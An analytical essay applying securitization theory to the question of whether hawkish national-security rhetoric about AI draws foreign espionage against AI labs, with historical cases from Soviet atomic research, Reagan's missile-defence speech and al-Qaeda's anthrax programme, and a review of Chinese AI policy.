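# Treating AI as a national security matter and its effect on foreign spying against AI labs

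## Securitization theory and how intelligence services choose targets

In international relations, securitization is the process by which a political community comes to treat an issue as a threat to its survival and therefore accepts measures it would normally refuse. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard form of the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their approach is known as the Copenhagen School, and later researchers have applied it well beyond armies and borders. In *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, Wertman and Kaunert (2022) list migration, water shortages and epidemics among its subjects.

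American politicians, official commissions and AI companies now describe advanced AI as something on which national survival may depend. One commission has recommended a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a state-funded crash programme to build, before rivals do, AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The speakers want to persuade legislators and voters at home, but foreign intelligence services can also read their statements and may learn from them what is worth stealing from AI labs, the companies and institutes that develop the most capable models. The statements may also lead governments and companies to protect those labs better. Securitization theory cannot show which effect is larger, but it provides terms for analysing the problem.

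### The parts of a securitizing move

Securitization theory grew out of the philosophy of speech acts, which are utterances that perform an action, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. Its premise, according to *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016), is that the word "security" can change social reality as well as describe it. Copenhagen theorists therefore ask who declared a threat, to whom, and what the declaration made possible, rather than whether the threat is real. Realists, by contrast, take threats to be objective facts that states perceive more or less accurately.

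This invented sentence, typical of one strand of American argument, contains the parts of a securitizing move: "If a rival state builds AGI before we do, our free nation will not survive, so Congress must fund a crash programme now and exempt it from the usual rules."

| Part | Meaning | In the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | The person or body declaring the threat | The speaker: a senator, a commission, a chief executive |
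| Referent object | The thing under threat, which has a claim to survive | The free nation |
| Existential threat | A danger to the foundations of the existing order | A rival's reaching AGI first |
| Audience | Those whom the speaker must persuade | Congress, and the voters behind it |
| Extraordinary measures | Steps outside normal politics | A crash programme exempt from the usual rules |

Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka add a "referent subject", the entity that does the threatening, which in this case is the rival state. The scheme therefore includes the rival as the source of danger but not as a listener.

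A public claim of this kind is only a securitizing move. Securitization happens when the audience accepts it, which means both agreeing that the threat is existential and backing the proposed measures. Wertman and Kaunert connect these two requirements to Paul Roe's stages of identification and mobilization. A legislature can easily complete one stage without the other, for example by agreeing that a rival's AGI would be a catastrophe but voting against funding the proposed measures.

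Much of what companies write about AI and security does not amount even to a securitizing move. When the US government invited comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, Amazon replied that policies to "enhance technological dynamism and open markets" best served the country's economic and national security interests. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this reply as part of its evidence that the industry has thoroughly adopted a national security framing. That claim may well be right, but in the quoted statement Amazon named no threat to anyone's survival and asked for nothing exceptional, so the statement does not meet the 1998 definition of a securitizing move.

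Thierry Balzacq uses a looser definition of securitization, which drops the line between normal and exceptional politics and counts metaphors, images and policy tools as well as speeches. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, apply the concept even more broadly in practice. They treat the European Union's AI Act, an American executive order and Chinese governance documents all as places where states turn a sense of threat into administration. This approach is sensible for comparing regulation but poor for tracing effects on spies, because if nearly every official text about AI counts as securitization, there is no period of low securitization to compare with a period of high securitization.

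Hawkish framing is a narrower idea, which means describing AI as a contest between states that one side must win. It overlaps with securitization, but either can occur without the other. A scientist who warns that AI could kill everyone and demands emergency controls is making a securitizing move, but not a hawkish one. A minister who wants to "win" at AI for the sake of exports is hawkish without claiming that survival is at stake. An intelligence service might learn something from either person's statements.

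### Who is listening

The audience is the most criticized part of securitization theory. Whether securitization has occurred depends on the audience's acceptance, yet the 1998 book gives only a vague test for this, that the claim must resonate enough for emergency measures to be justifiable. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka collect the complaints, including Wæver's own admission that "audience" needs a better definition. One scholar they discuss, writing about trafficking in Central Asia, proposed treating a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees and nobody has said how much change is enough. Stritzel (2007) finds unresolved tensions between the speech act, the speaker and the audience. Rita Floyd would drop the audience from the analysis because she thinks it reflects Wæver's view of how security policy ought to work. *'Return to sender'* (2025), a conference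 paper, still calls the who, what and where of the audience a persistent gap.

One revision of the theory divides the audience into several. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own standards of persuasion, and uses them to explain why Total Information Awareness, an American surveillance programme, failed in 2003. The defence secretary, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee all supported it, but the Senate stopped it. Roe makes a similar point about Britain's decision to invade Iraq. Tony Blair never won over the public, but he won the parliamentary vote he needed.

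These listeners are all domestic. Foreign governments appear in the literature mostly as friends whose help a speaker wants. Wertman and Kaunert separate a legal audience, whose consent the state's own rules require, from a political audience, whose support the speaker merely believes to be necessary. George H. W. Bush could have attacked Iraq in 1991 without the Soviet Union's approval, but he thought he needed it. Menachem Begin bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 without telling Washington in advance, whereas Ehud Olmert in 2007 cared a great deal whether Washington would object to an attack on Syria's reactor. Their longest case is Austria-Hungary in July 1914, where Germany is a political audience because the emperor would not go to war without German backing. The framework gives Serbia and Russia no role as listeners, although they also had good reason to follow what Vienna was saying.

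One of the examples does include a foreign audience, meaning a rival state that hears a statement and draws its own conclusions. Before the 1967 war, Gamal Abdel Nasser moved Egyptian troops across the Suez Canal, closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and publicly declared that he aimed to destroy Israel. The Israeli army concluded that Egypt's forces were an existential threat. It is hard to tell how much Nasser's words contributed to that conclusion, because they came with a blockade and an army, and the Israelis would have worried about the army even if he had said nothing.

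Work on the security dilemma comes closer. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the dilemma arises because a state that takes steps to protect itself cannot prove to others that the steps are defensive, so the others take precautions and everyone ends up less safe. Van Rythoven (2020) applies this logic to speech in *The Securitization Dilemma*. Someone deciding whether to describe a thing as a threat acts under uncertainty and may set off consequences that nobody wanted. He holds speakers responsible for those consequences, including the ones they did not foresee.

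Wilhelmsen and Hjermann (2022), in *Russian Certainty of NATO Hostility*, tested a version of the idea by tracing how Russian officials described NATO in 34 defence ministry texts and 122 foreign ministry texts from 2014 to 2020. They argue that over those years doubt about NATO's intentions gave way to certainty that it was hostile. They add that leaders who have rallied their public around an enemy can hardly contradict themselves later without losing credibility at home. If so, a government that has spent years presenting a rival as a threat will find it difficult to reassure that rival afterwards. Wilhelmsen (2020), in *Spiraling toward a New Cold War in the North?*, studied Norway and Russia between 2014 and 2018 and found that each increasingly presented the other as a threat across many policy areas at once.

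Neither study fully establishes how a foreign audience interprets what a government says. Wilhelmsen and Hjermann explicitly exclude NATO's reading of Russian conduct from their inquiry, and official texts record what governments said but don't establish why they said it. A foreign audience also reads in its own terms. Guo and Zhang measured which words appear near "safety" in policy documents from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, the closest words were "robustness" and "reliability". In the Chinese texts, the corresponding word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security, and the closest word was "stability". A Chinese official might therefore find more about state security in an American document on AI safety than its drafters intended, though Guo and Zhang did not test this.

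### What is established and what is an extension

Securitization scholars have studied at length how speakers present issues as existential threats, how audiences sometimes agree, and how that agreement opens the way to unusual measures. But a contributor to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, objects that the theory describes a process and falls well short of a fully specified causal account. The studies above offer some support, mostly from close reading, for the claim that two governments' hostile descriptions of each other feed a spiral.

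The claim that an intelligence service responds to a securitizing move by spying harder on AI labs extends securitization theory to an audience and an outcome it was not built to explain. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, comes close to connecting the two subjects. He treats the securitization of AI as dependent on whether audiences accept it, and separately lists espionage, reverse-engineering and the movement of staff as ways for state programmes to absorb commercial advances. But he does not argue that securitization causes espionage, and the paper is a conceptual scheme without data.

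Congress has to accept both the threat and the remedy before anything happens, but a rival's intelligence chief can learn from the debate without accepting either. He may think the talk of survival absurd and still notice that the Americans believe a particular technology is decisive and are arguing about how to fund it. So a securitizing move that fails at home can be as informative abroad as one that succeeds. Conversely, when officials persuade a small circle in secret, as Wertman and Kaunert note happens in some security decisions, foreigners have much less to overhear.

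### From a government's wish to a theft

Governments keep their intelligence priorities secret, so outsiders can describe only in outline how a government's wishes lead to theft. Political leaders and ministries say what they want to know or have, and officials turn those wishes into a ranked list. A target's place on the list is its collection priority. The services then divide the work according to their means. One unit reads published papers and company filings, another breaks into networks, and a third looks for people to recruit. Staff and money are limited, so a target's rank matters more than any absolute judgement of its importance. When an AI lab moves up the list, the services move hackers and case officers to it from other work.

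Intelligence services don't do all of the spying themselves. A government can hire a contractor to enter a particular network, or a contractor can break in first and look for an official buyer afterwards. A recruited insider may answer to a case officer, or may take files to a new employer who has state backing. These looser arrangements give public statements more ways to influence which targets are chosen. Ministers have classified briefings, but a contractor guessing what will sell next year relies partly on newspapers, and a speech calling AI the decisive technology of the century is a fairly clear market signal.

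The lab itself holds four kinds of assets worth stealing, including model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can use the model without paying to train it, provided he has the chips and software to run it. The weights lose value as newer models appear. Algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training or running models more effectively, stay useful for longer because a rival can apply them to its own next model. They are also harder to protect, because the essential part of a method may fit in a short document or an engineer's memory.

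Plans are the third kind: training schedules, chip orders, dealings with government, security arrangements. They may do nothing to help a rival build a model, but they tell it how much time it has. Access to staff, finally, is mostly a means to the other three. An employee's email account shows who works on what, and makes the next deceptive message more believable. (Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, needs no break-in at all, and raises separate questions about what counts as theft.)

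*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to build superhuman AI, treats the theft of model weights as a significant danger to any American lead and doubts that security can ever be perfect. The human weaknesses it lists are error, ideology, bribery and extortion. Even a lab that encrypted every file could employ someone whose debts made them vulnerable to bribery.

### The two hypotheses

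The attraction hypothesis is that rivals learn from hawkish framing how valuable an AI lab is and so give it higher priority as an intelligence target. The protection hypothesis is that the same framing leads to defences that nobody would otherwise have built. Both can be true, so evidence for one does not refute the other.

Suppose a service judges a target by *pV* − *c*, where *V* is the value it places on the material, *p* is the chance of getting it, and *c* is what it expects to lose by trying, including through exposure. Attraction raises *V*, while protection lowers *p* and raises *c*. With invented numbers, if *V* is 100 and *p* is 0.4, an attempt is worth 40 before subtracting *c*. A wave of speeches that lifts *V* to 150 makes the attempt worth 60. If the speeches also prompt new defences that halve *p*, the attempt is worth 30, less than at the start, so on these figures the speeches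 eventually benefit the lab. But there is a defence lag between a public warning and the working protection it prompts, and later defences cannot undo the copying of weights during that time.

Speeches that present AI as a national security matter can attract foreign spying in two ways. A rival that had underrated AI may learn its value from them and want the technology for itself, and a rival that already knew its value may become afraid of the speaker's intentions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) places AI in a world where states guard their relative power and a rising state alarms the others, and *The Manhattan Trap* quotes the view that a state left behind could see the deployment of transformative AI as a threat to its existence. A frightened rival would then be making a securitizing move of its own. Its intelligence service would probably look for plans that show how far along the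 other side is, while a service that has just discovered the technology's value would probably go first for weights and algorithmic secrets, though in practice either service would likely take both kinds of information if it could.

A weak point of the protection hypothesis is that securitization licenses whatever measures the audience accepts, and those need not be defensive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates an almost irresistible case against regulating the industry. If Congress accepts that the country must win a race, it may decide to remove obstacles, and it could see a compulsory security standard for labs as one. Labs would then attract more attention from foreign intelligence services without getting more protection.

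Four questions, put to each case in turn, keep the evidence in order.

1. **What did the statement tell a rival that it did not know?** Any state can follow research papers, product launches and chip purchases. China had its own national AI plan in 2017, so a later American speech on the general importance of AI was unlikely to be news in Beijing. News would be something more specific: which lab is ahead, how badly it guards its weights, what a government is about to fund.

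2. **Did attacks change afterwards?** The public sees only attacks that somebody detected and chose to disclose. A warning makes defenders look harder, and people who look harder find more, so reports can rise while the true number stays flat. The choice of targets may be more telling than the count, especially if attackers turn to people or institutions that a public debate had just made prominent.

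3. **Did defences change?** A promise, a budget line and a working control are different things, and months or years may separate them. Only the last lowers a thief's chance of success.

4. **What else could explain either change?** AI models became far more valuable over the same years in which the rhetoric grew louder, and any competent service would have noticed without help from politicians. Worsening relations between states can produce both the speeches and the spying. Limits on chip exports make a stolen shortcut more useful to the country that cannot buy the chips. Cause may also run backwards, since officials often warn about theft because they have already caught someone at it.

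## Earlier cases: the atomic bomb, missile defence and biological weapons

### The missing fission papers

In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without anything striking them. Two years later Flyorov was a junior air force officer, trying to persuade the Soviet government to build an atomic bomb. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he came across recent foreign journals by chance and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from them. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and that all their results were classified, and he used the missing articles as part of his evidence to the government.

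His reasoning depended on knowing what the journals used to contain, and someone new to the subject would probably have noticed nothing odd. Soviet physicists had first learned of fission from foreign journals in February 1939, and Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton published their own papers on chain reactions over the next two years. The foreign papers then stopped, though sources differ on when. Дьяков and Гуревич (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of the Leningrad institute where Flyorov worked, date the change to the middle of 1940. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, date it to the end of that year.

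Secrecy can therefore reveal that work is important while still protecting much of its content. Flyorov could infer from the gap that somebody thought the subject worth hiding, but not how to build a reactor or a bomb. His teacher Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet project, had told a conference in November 1940 that unless other routes were found, a chain reaction would require very effective new ways of separating isotopes of uranium or hydrogen. By 1941 Enrico Fermi was pursuing another route in the United States, using uranium and graphite, but Soviet physicists could not read about it in journals.

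The journals may have mainly strengthened a conviction Flyorov already held. In December 1941 he had already got leave to travel to Kazan, where he told a small presidium of the Academy of Sciences that an atomic bomb was possible. They listened with interest but made no decision. He then sent Kurchatov a letter with pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. When Kurchatov did not answer, Flyorov wrote to Stalin, warning that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work at home. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, which quotes this line. The fate of the originals of Flyorov's letters to the government is also unclear, according to Дьяков and Гуревич, though their content is well known.

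Flyorov had more success with Sergei Kaftanov, who oversaw science for the State Defence Committee, the body that ran the Soviet war effort. He told Kaftanov, in a passage that Astrakhan State University reproduces, that the first state to make a nuclear bomb could dictate its terms to the world. Kaftanov and Kurchatov both confirmed receiving letters from him. The American policy of saying nothing therefore helped to produce some very hawkish arguments in Russia.

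### What Soviet intelligence already knew

By October 1941, months before Flyorov wrote to Stalin, Soviet intelligence held one of the two reports of the MAUD Committee, a British body that had analysed the military use of atomic energy and recommended how to expand the work. The report was far more informative than the absence of papers from a physics journal. This makes it hard to credit the missing papers with starting the Soviet bomb project, though some Russian accounts come close to doing so. Astrakhan State University, for example, calls the letter to Kaftanov decisive.

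Soviet spies were evidently targeting atomic research by the end of 1941, before Flyorov made his observation in 1942. The Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook No.1* contains notes that a former KGB officer took from the service's files. In an entry for 17 December 1941, an officer code-named Vadim reports that two American scientists, Harold Urey and George Pegram, had visited Britain in November in connection with uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb. His agent John Cairncross had not managed to learn the purpose of the visit and, according to the entry, had been given an assignment. On 1 April 1942, a report from New York relayed a Columbia University instructor's remark to an old friend that he and a group of prominent scientists were working urgently on a bomb of enormous destructive power.

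Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, was particularly sceptical of the 1941 material. He thought it was probably a ploy to draw the Soviet Union into a costly scientific dead end. Kovalchuk and colleagues give a more favourable account, in which Beria treated the information with the utmost care, but that is compatible with distrust. The silence in the journals that Flyorov noticed could have helped with such doubts, because it was harder to fake than a report. A hostile service can forge a report and let an agent find it, but to fake the silence, Western governments would have had to stop a large number of physicists from publishing. The silence was therefore hard to dismiss as a trick, though it was weak evidence about the details. I know of nothing to suggest that Beria weighed it in this way.

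The sequence of decisions doesn't show who persuaded whom. A government commission agreed on 5 June 1942 to release Flyorov and other physicists from the army. In September Kaftanov and the physicist Abram Ioffe proposed to the State Defence Committee that the country take up the work. Kaftanov hardly needed a letter to understand the issue, since he had visited the Berlin laboratory where Otto Hahn discovered fission. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, Beria compiled a fact sheet for Stalin that autumn from an analysis of intelligence on foreign research. On 28 September the committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume work on atomic energy and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Kovalchuk and colleagues attribute the decision to the opinions of several scientists, supported by intelligence. That seems about right, though how much Flyorov's inference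 contributed is unknown.

None of this shows that secrecy made the Soviet Union spy harder. Flyorov was asking for laboratories, and the spying had already begun. He may still have affected the spying indirectly. Kovalchuk and colleagues argue that the intelligence would have been useless without further calculations by Soviet physicists, so a country that starts its own programme gets more out of what its agents steal. In the simple model of a spy's choice, *V* rises because the country can now use the stolen information.

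### Reagan's speech of March 1983

On 23 March 1983, Ronald Reagan announced on television a research effort meant to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. He was addressing American voters, but within days Yuri Andropov, the Soviet general secretary, accused the United States of trying to disarm his country.

It is harder to establish whether the speech raised missile defence in the KGB's ranking of targets. The best-known KGB tasking document of the period dates from February 1983, a month before Reagan spoke, and ordered the London station to look for signs of preparation for a nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, later published it with the historian Christopher Andrew. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who spied for France, had handed over Soviet lists of wanted Western technology in 1981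 and 1982. Both sources show strong Soviet interest in American military plans and technology, but they predate the speech and so cannot show what it changed. Testing the claim that Reagan attracted additional spying would require comparing the rank of missile defence in tasking documents from before and after March 1983. Without that comparison, the claim is only plausible.

There is better evidence on whether Soviet planners took Reagan at his word. Pavel Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), used official Soviet documents to trace the response. He found that the American programme caused serious concern, but that the Soviet Union quickly identified ways to avoid a technological race. Soviet efforts went into advanced missiles and anti-satellite systems that could counter a defence, rather than into building a similar one. The planners therefore had reason to react even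 if they did not believe in a perfect shield.

A state that wants to copy a technology would tell its spies to get designs, while one that wants to defeat it would ask for its weak points and timetable. If the speech did redirect Soviet collection, Podvig's findings on the Soviet response suggest that it was towards weak points and timetables. This is my inference, and no tasking document discussed here confirms it.

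### Al-Zawahiri's memo

Only the third case, biological weapons, includes a private statement by an adversary about where he got the idea. After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul that the seller claimed came from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. One held a message to Atef, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, about a book he had been reading on germ and chemical warfare. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message at length. Al-Zawahiri wrote that these weapons were extremely dangerous, but that al-Qaeda "only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy, he explained, kept worrying aloud that such weapons were simple to make from materials that were easy to get.

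In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, which occurs when merely drawing attention to a potent idea or piece of data increases risk, even though the idea is already "known". Unlike an ordinary leak, an attention hazard doesn't require anyone to reveal a secret, and nobody revealed one to al-Zawahiri. The references he attached for Atef were to published books and to articles in journals such as *Science* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which anyone could have looked up years earlier.

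The Combating Terrorism Center suggests a possible source of the concern. In November 1997 William Cohen, the American defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same quantity of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. The message does not name Cohen, but a photograph of the scene was allegedly found in Afghanistan. Cohen wanted to alarm Americans about a weapon they were neglecting. If al-Zawahiri had him in mind, the warning also reached al-Qaeda.

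Al-Zawahiri's "only" is also doubtful. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Al-Qaeda's formal structure had included a committee on such weapons since the early 1990s, and bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. Harmouch (2026) therefore attributes al-Qaeda's work to a longstanding ambition.

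According to one press report, bin Laden's followers had germ weapons even before al-Zawahiri wrote. Sharaf-al-Din (1999) reported on 6 March that defendants before an Egyptian military court had confessed that men loyal to bin Laden had obtained biological agents by post for a small sum. I put little weight on this, because it rests on confessions in a military trial and the later history of the anthrax programme makes it hard to believe.

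The two sets of evidence fit together, though not perfectly, if al-Zawahiri was talking only about biological weapons. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, which relies on a manuscript by a purported member of al-Qaeda's leadership council, the group's early debates treated weapons of mass destruction as a deterrent against the United States. Its leaders thought nuclear weapons would be the most convincing deterrent and tried to get those first. On this reading, al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of mass destruction, and American warnings turned some of its interest towards biological ones. However, Bergen, in *The Osama bin Laden I Know*, glosses "these weapons" as chemical and biological, and it is hard to see how al-Qaeda's leaders could have been unaware of chemical weapons after the Tokyo attack.

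I think the memo is good evidence that public concern can steer an adversary who is already looking for a weapon, but weak evidence that it can make an adversary want one in the first place. A skeptic could add that al-Zawahiri was trying to persuade a colleague, and that citing the enemy's fear would help his case. But he was writing in private and had no obvious reason to invent the story.

Al-Zawahiri and Atef started a programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, but it mostly failed. Al-Zawahiri had written that finding a specialist was the fastest, safest and cheapest way, and the group approached scientists who had access to collections of microbes. Its first recruit, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. The replacement had only a bachelor's degree. The group abandoned its laboratory in Kandahar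 when the invasion came, although an American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies first estimated. The warnings had drawn al-Qaeda's attention to a weapon that was much harder to make than they implied. Beria had feared that kind of wasted effort in 1941, though nobody in Washington seems to have intended to cause it.

### What carries over to AI

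The biggest difference is that companies advertise AI. Flyorov had to deduce the value of fission research from a gap in the journals, and al-Zawahiri learned about germ weapons from a book and other people's expressed worries. A foreign official who wants to know what an American model can do can often buy access and try it. Companies also publish test results and tell investors how much they are spending. A spying campaign that follows a speech about AI could therefore just as easily be a response to a product launch.

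Silence is also harder to interpret than it was in 1940. Academic physicists normally published, so when they all stopped there were few innocent explanations. AI companies routinely withhold methods for commercial reasons, so a missing paper may mean only that it would have helped a competitor. A sudden change could still be informative, for example if a lab stopped publishing on one technique but continued to publish on everything else. Asking officials and labs to say less therefore does not fully solve the attention hazard. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable.

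Attention hazards probably matter most for actors who know little about AI. A state with strong AI researchers has many people who, like Flyorov, can tell it what is important. A small intelligence service or a contractor looking for something to sell may not, and could learn from a public warning that AI labs are worth attacking. Al-Qaeda's search for scientists with access to microbe collections suggests that such actors might begin by looking for an insider.

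The content of the warning also matters. Al-Zawahiri recalled his enemies saying that the weapons were easy to make, which is a claim about feasibility as much as danger. The closest equivalent in AI is a public statement that labs guard their model weights badly. A rival that already knows the weights are valuable may still learn from such a statement that they are easier to steal than it had assumed, and so raise its estimate of *p*.

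## How China came to treat AI as a security matter

American speeches about AI can make China more eager to steal it only if they add to what Chinese leaders already believe. After July 2017, they could add little about the technology's general importance. That month the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition. The plan aimed to match the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) also dates the top leaders' close attention to AI from 2017.

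### From AlphaGo to the 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Chinese player, in Wuzhen. The authorities barred Chinese websites from broadcasting the second match, even as written commentary, probably because they did not want the public to watch an American company's program humiliate a national champion.

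Between the two matches, in October 2016, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and a national plan for AI research. Both dealt mostly with research funding, regulation and jobs. The research plan noted that China had overtaken the United States in published papers on deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo. But neither document claimed that America's survival was at stake, so neither was a securitizing move, and both were barely hawkish. Beijing could still learn from them that the American government was preparing a strategy, which is more specific than anything in general talk about AI.

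The State Council's plan followed nine months later. It says that the major developed countries were issuing AI policies to gain the initiative, so Chinese officials had evidently been reading foreign documents. When the plan came out, Paul Mozur of *The New York Times* reported that two professors who had advised the government on AI both thought Lee's defeat by AlphaGo had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. Only two people gave this account, but they were close to the process.

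American influence probably affected the timing and ambition of the 2017 plan more than its existence. The State Council had already listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" programme in 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee. Jeffrey Ding noted in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) that provinces and companies had made AI plans well before the central government adopted a national one. On this account, the central government used the 2017 plan to recognize and expand work already under way, much of it for profit.

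The political scientist Jinghan Zeng found a similar pattern in Chinese-language scholarly writing on the military use of AI. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) reports that the United States has a place in this writing that no other country shares. Chinese strategists measure their progress against America's and treat the American armed forces as a model to copy. American success makes them anxious and, Zeng argues, has sped up China's plans. He also found much admiration, and more interest in catching up than in overtaking. But his evidence comes from scholars' writings, and the scholars were anxious mainly about American success rather than American speeches.

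### Security talk for Chinese listeners

China's government makes securitizing moves too, and its main audience is also at home. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) applies securitization theory to official Chinese statements about AI. Zeng argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. This makes sense if provinces and private firms do much of the work, because Beijing then has to persuade people as well as give orders. Old anxieties about technological weakness and the Communist Party's concern for its hold on power made the message easier to accept, and rivalry with other great powers strengthened it.

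Zeng thinks the strategy helps convince a domestic audience but could backfire by turning China's AI industry inward and damaging the leadership ambitions the strategy was meant to serve.

His study is good evidence of what the government wanted Chinese listeners to think, but weaker evidence of what leaders privately believed, since a government that needs provinces to spend money has a motive to exaggerate the threat. The study also appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it cannot show how Beijing received later American talk about AGI.

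Guo and Zhang covered more recent texts, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, with a method that depends less on the reader's judgement. They moved a window of 15 terms along each text and scored how strongly pairs of words went together, using normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log_2\dfrac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log_2 P(x,y)}$$

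Here *P*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain the word *x*, and *P*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both words. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means neither appears without the other. Guo and Zhang then linked associated words in a network. Degree centrality measures how many terms a term is linked to, while eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links to well-connected terms.

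| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | conformity assessment (0.455) | education (0.437) | generated content (0.484) |
| Closest word to "safety" or *anquan* | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |

They infer from these patterns that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States governs it as a system to make reliable, and China governs it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order.

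The American result looks fragile. "Robustness" and "reliability" each seem to occur only once in the entire American collection, near the word "safety". Guo and Zhang count each in exactly 15 windows, and a word that occurs once falls into 15 successive windows of 15 terms. The Chinese result is better supported. "Stability" falls into 135 windows, 128 of which also contain *anquan*, and the terms with the highest eigenvector centrality concern generated content and how to label it. Chinese regulators seem to have worried a great deal about what AI might tell the Chinese public.

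Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts record what governments intend, which may differ from what officials do, and that three years of documents give only a snapshot. More importantly for espionage, their collection consists of governance documents, so it largely leaves out the speeches about winning a race that a foreign audience might find alarming. They also conclude that the three governments are not really competing over a single asset, because each regulates a different object. That may be true of regulators, but stolen model weights work the same way however a ministry defines AI.

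*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) also describes a concern with public order. ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials afraid of falling behind and, separately, of losing ideological control and weakening the regime's security. They responded by regulating generative AI while pushing ahead with their own models. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then caused similar anxiety in the United States. Zeng calls this a security dilemma. In both countries, the alarm came from a product that people could use.

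### Does Beijing think AGI would decide the balance of power?

Chinese leaders think AI matters to national power. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called it "a strategic technology" leading a new round of scientific and industrial change, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*. Scholars at Huaqiao University went further in an article written after ChatGPT appeared, which CSIS translated as *A Reshaped World?*. They argued that leadership in AI research and applications would shape the distribution of global power.

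A much stronger claim is that the first state to build AGI would gain a lasting, perhaps unassailable, advantage over the rest. Leaders who believe this have reason to treat a few months' lead at an American lab as an emergency and to spy accordingly, while those who accept only the weaker claim will want good AI in factories, hospitals and the army but can tolerate being some months behind.

In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke made the best case that China's leaders do not hold the stronger belief. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods are promising but probably inadequate. The top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and it is unclear whether they want it. Their plans focus on spreading AI through the economy, for instance by getting more computing power and data to small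 and medium-sized firms. After Chinese models caught up with Western ones on some measures in 2024, the government put more effort into adoption, and there was no sign of a crash programme to build AGI.

China's backing of open-source models also supports their view. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would probably hesitate to let its companies give their best models away. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a country that is behind can gain users and influence by releasing models and has no lead to lose.

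A government would have reason to hide a crash programme, so the absence of a visible one is only limited evidence that China has none. Hiding a very large one would be difficult, though, given how many chips and power stations it would need. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also want to show that cooperation with China is possible. Xi may not share the advisers' views.

On the other side, the Politburo said in April 2023 that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and the Politburo did not define it. Some scientists with official standing do take superhuman AI seriously. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Andrew Yao, one of the leaders of China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, warning that sufficiently intelligent models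 "will deceive people" and calling for attention to existential risks. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to developing superhuman AI, has an interest in finding such statements. Yao's fear is also compatible with rejecting the stronger belief, because being first to build superhuman AI may bring no advantage if nobody can control it.

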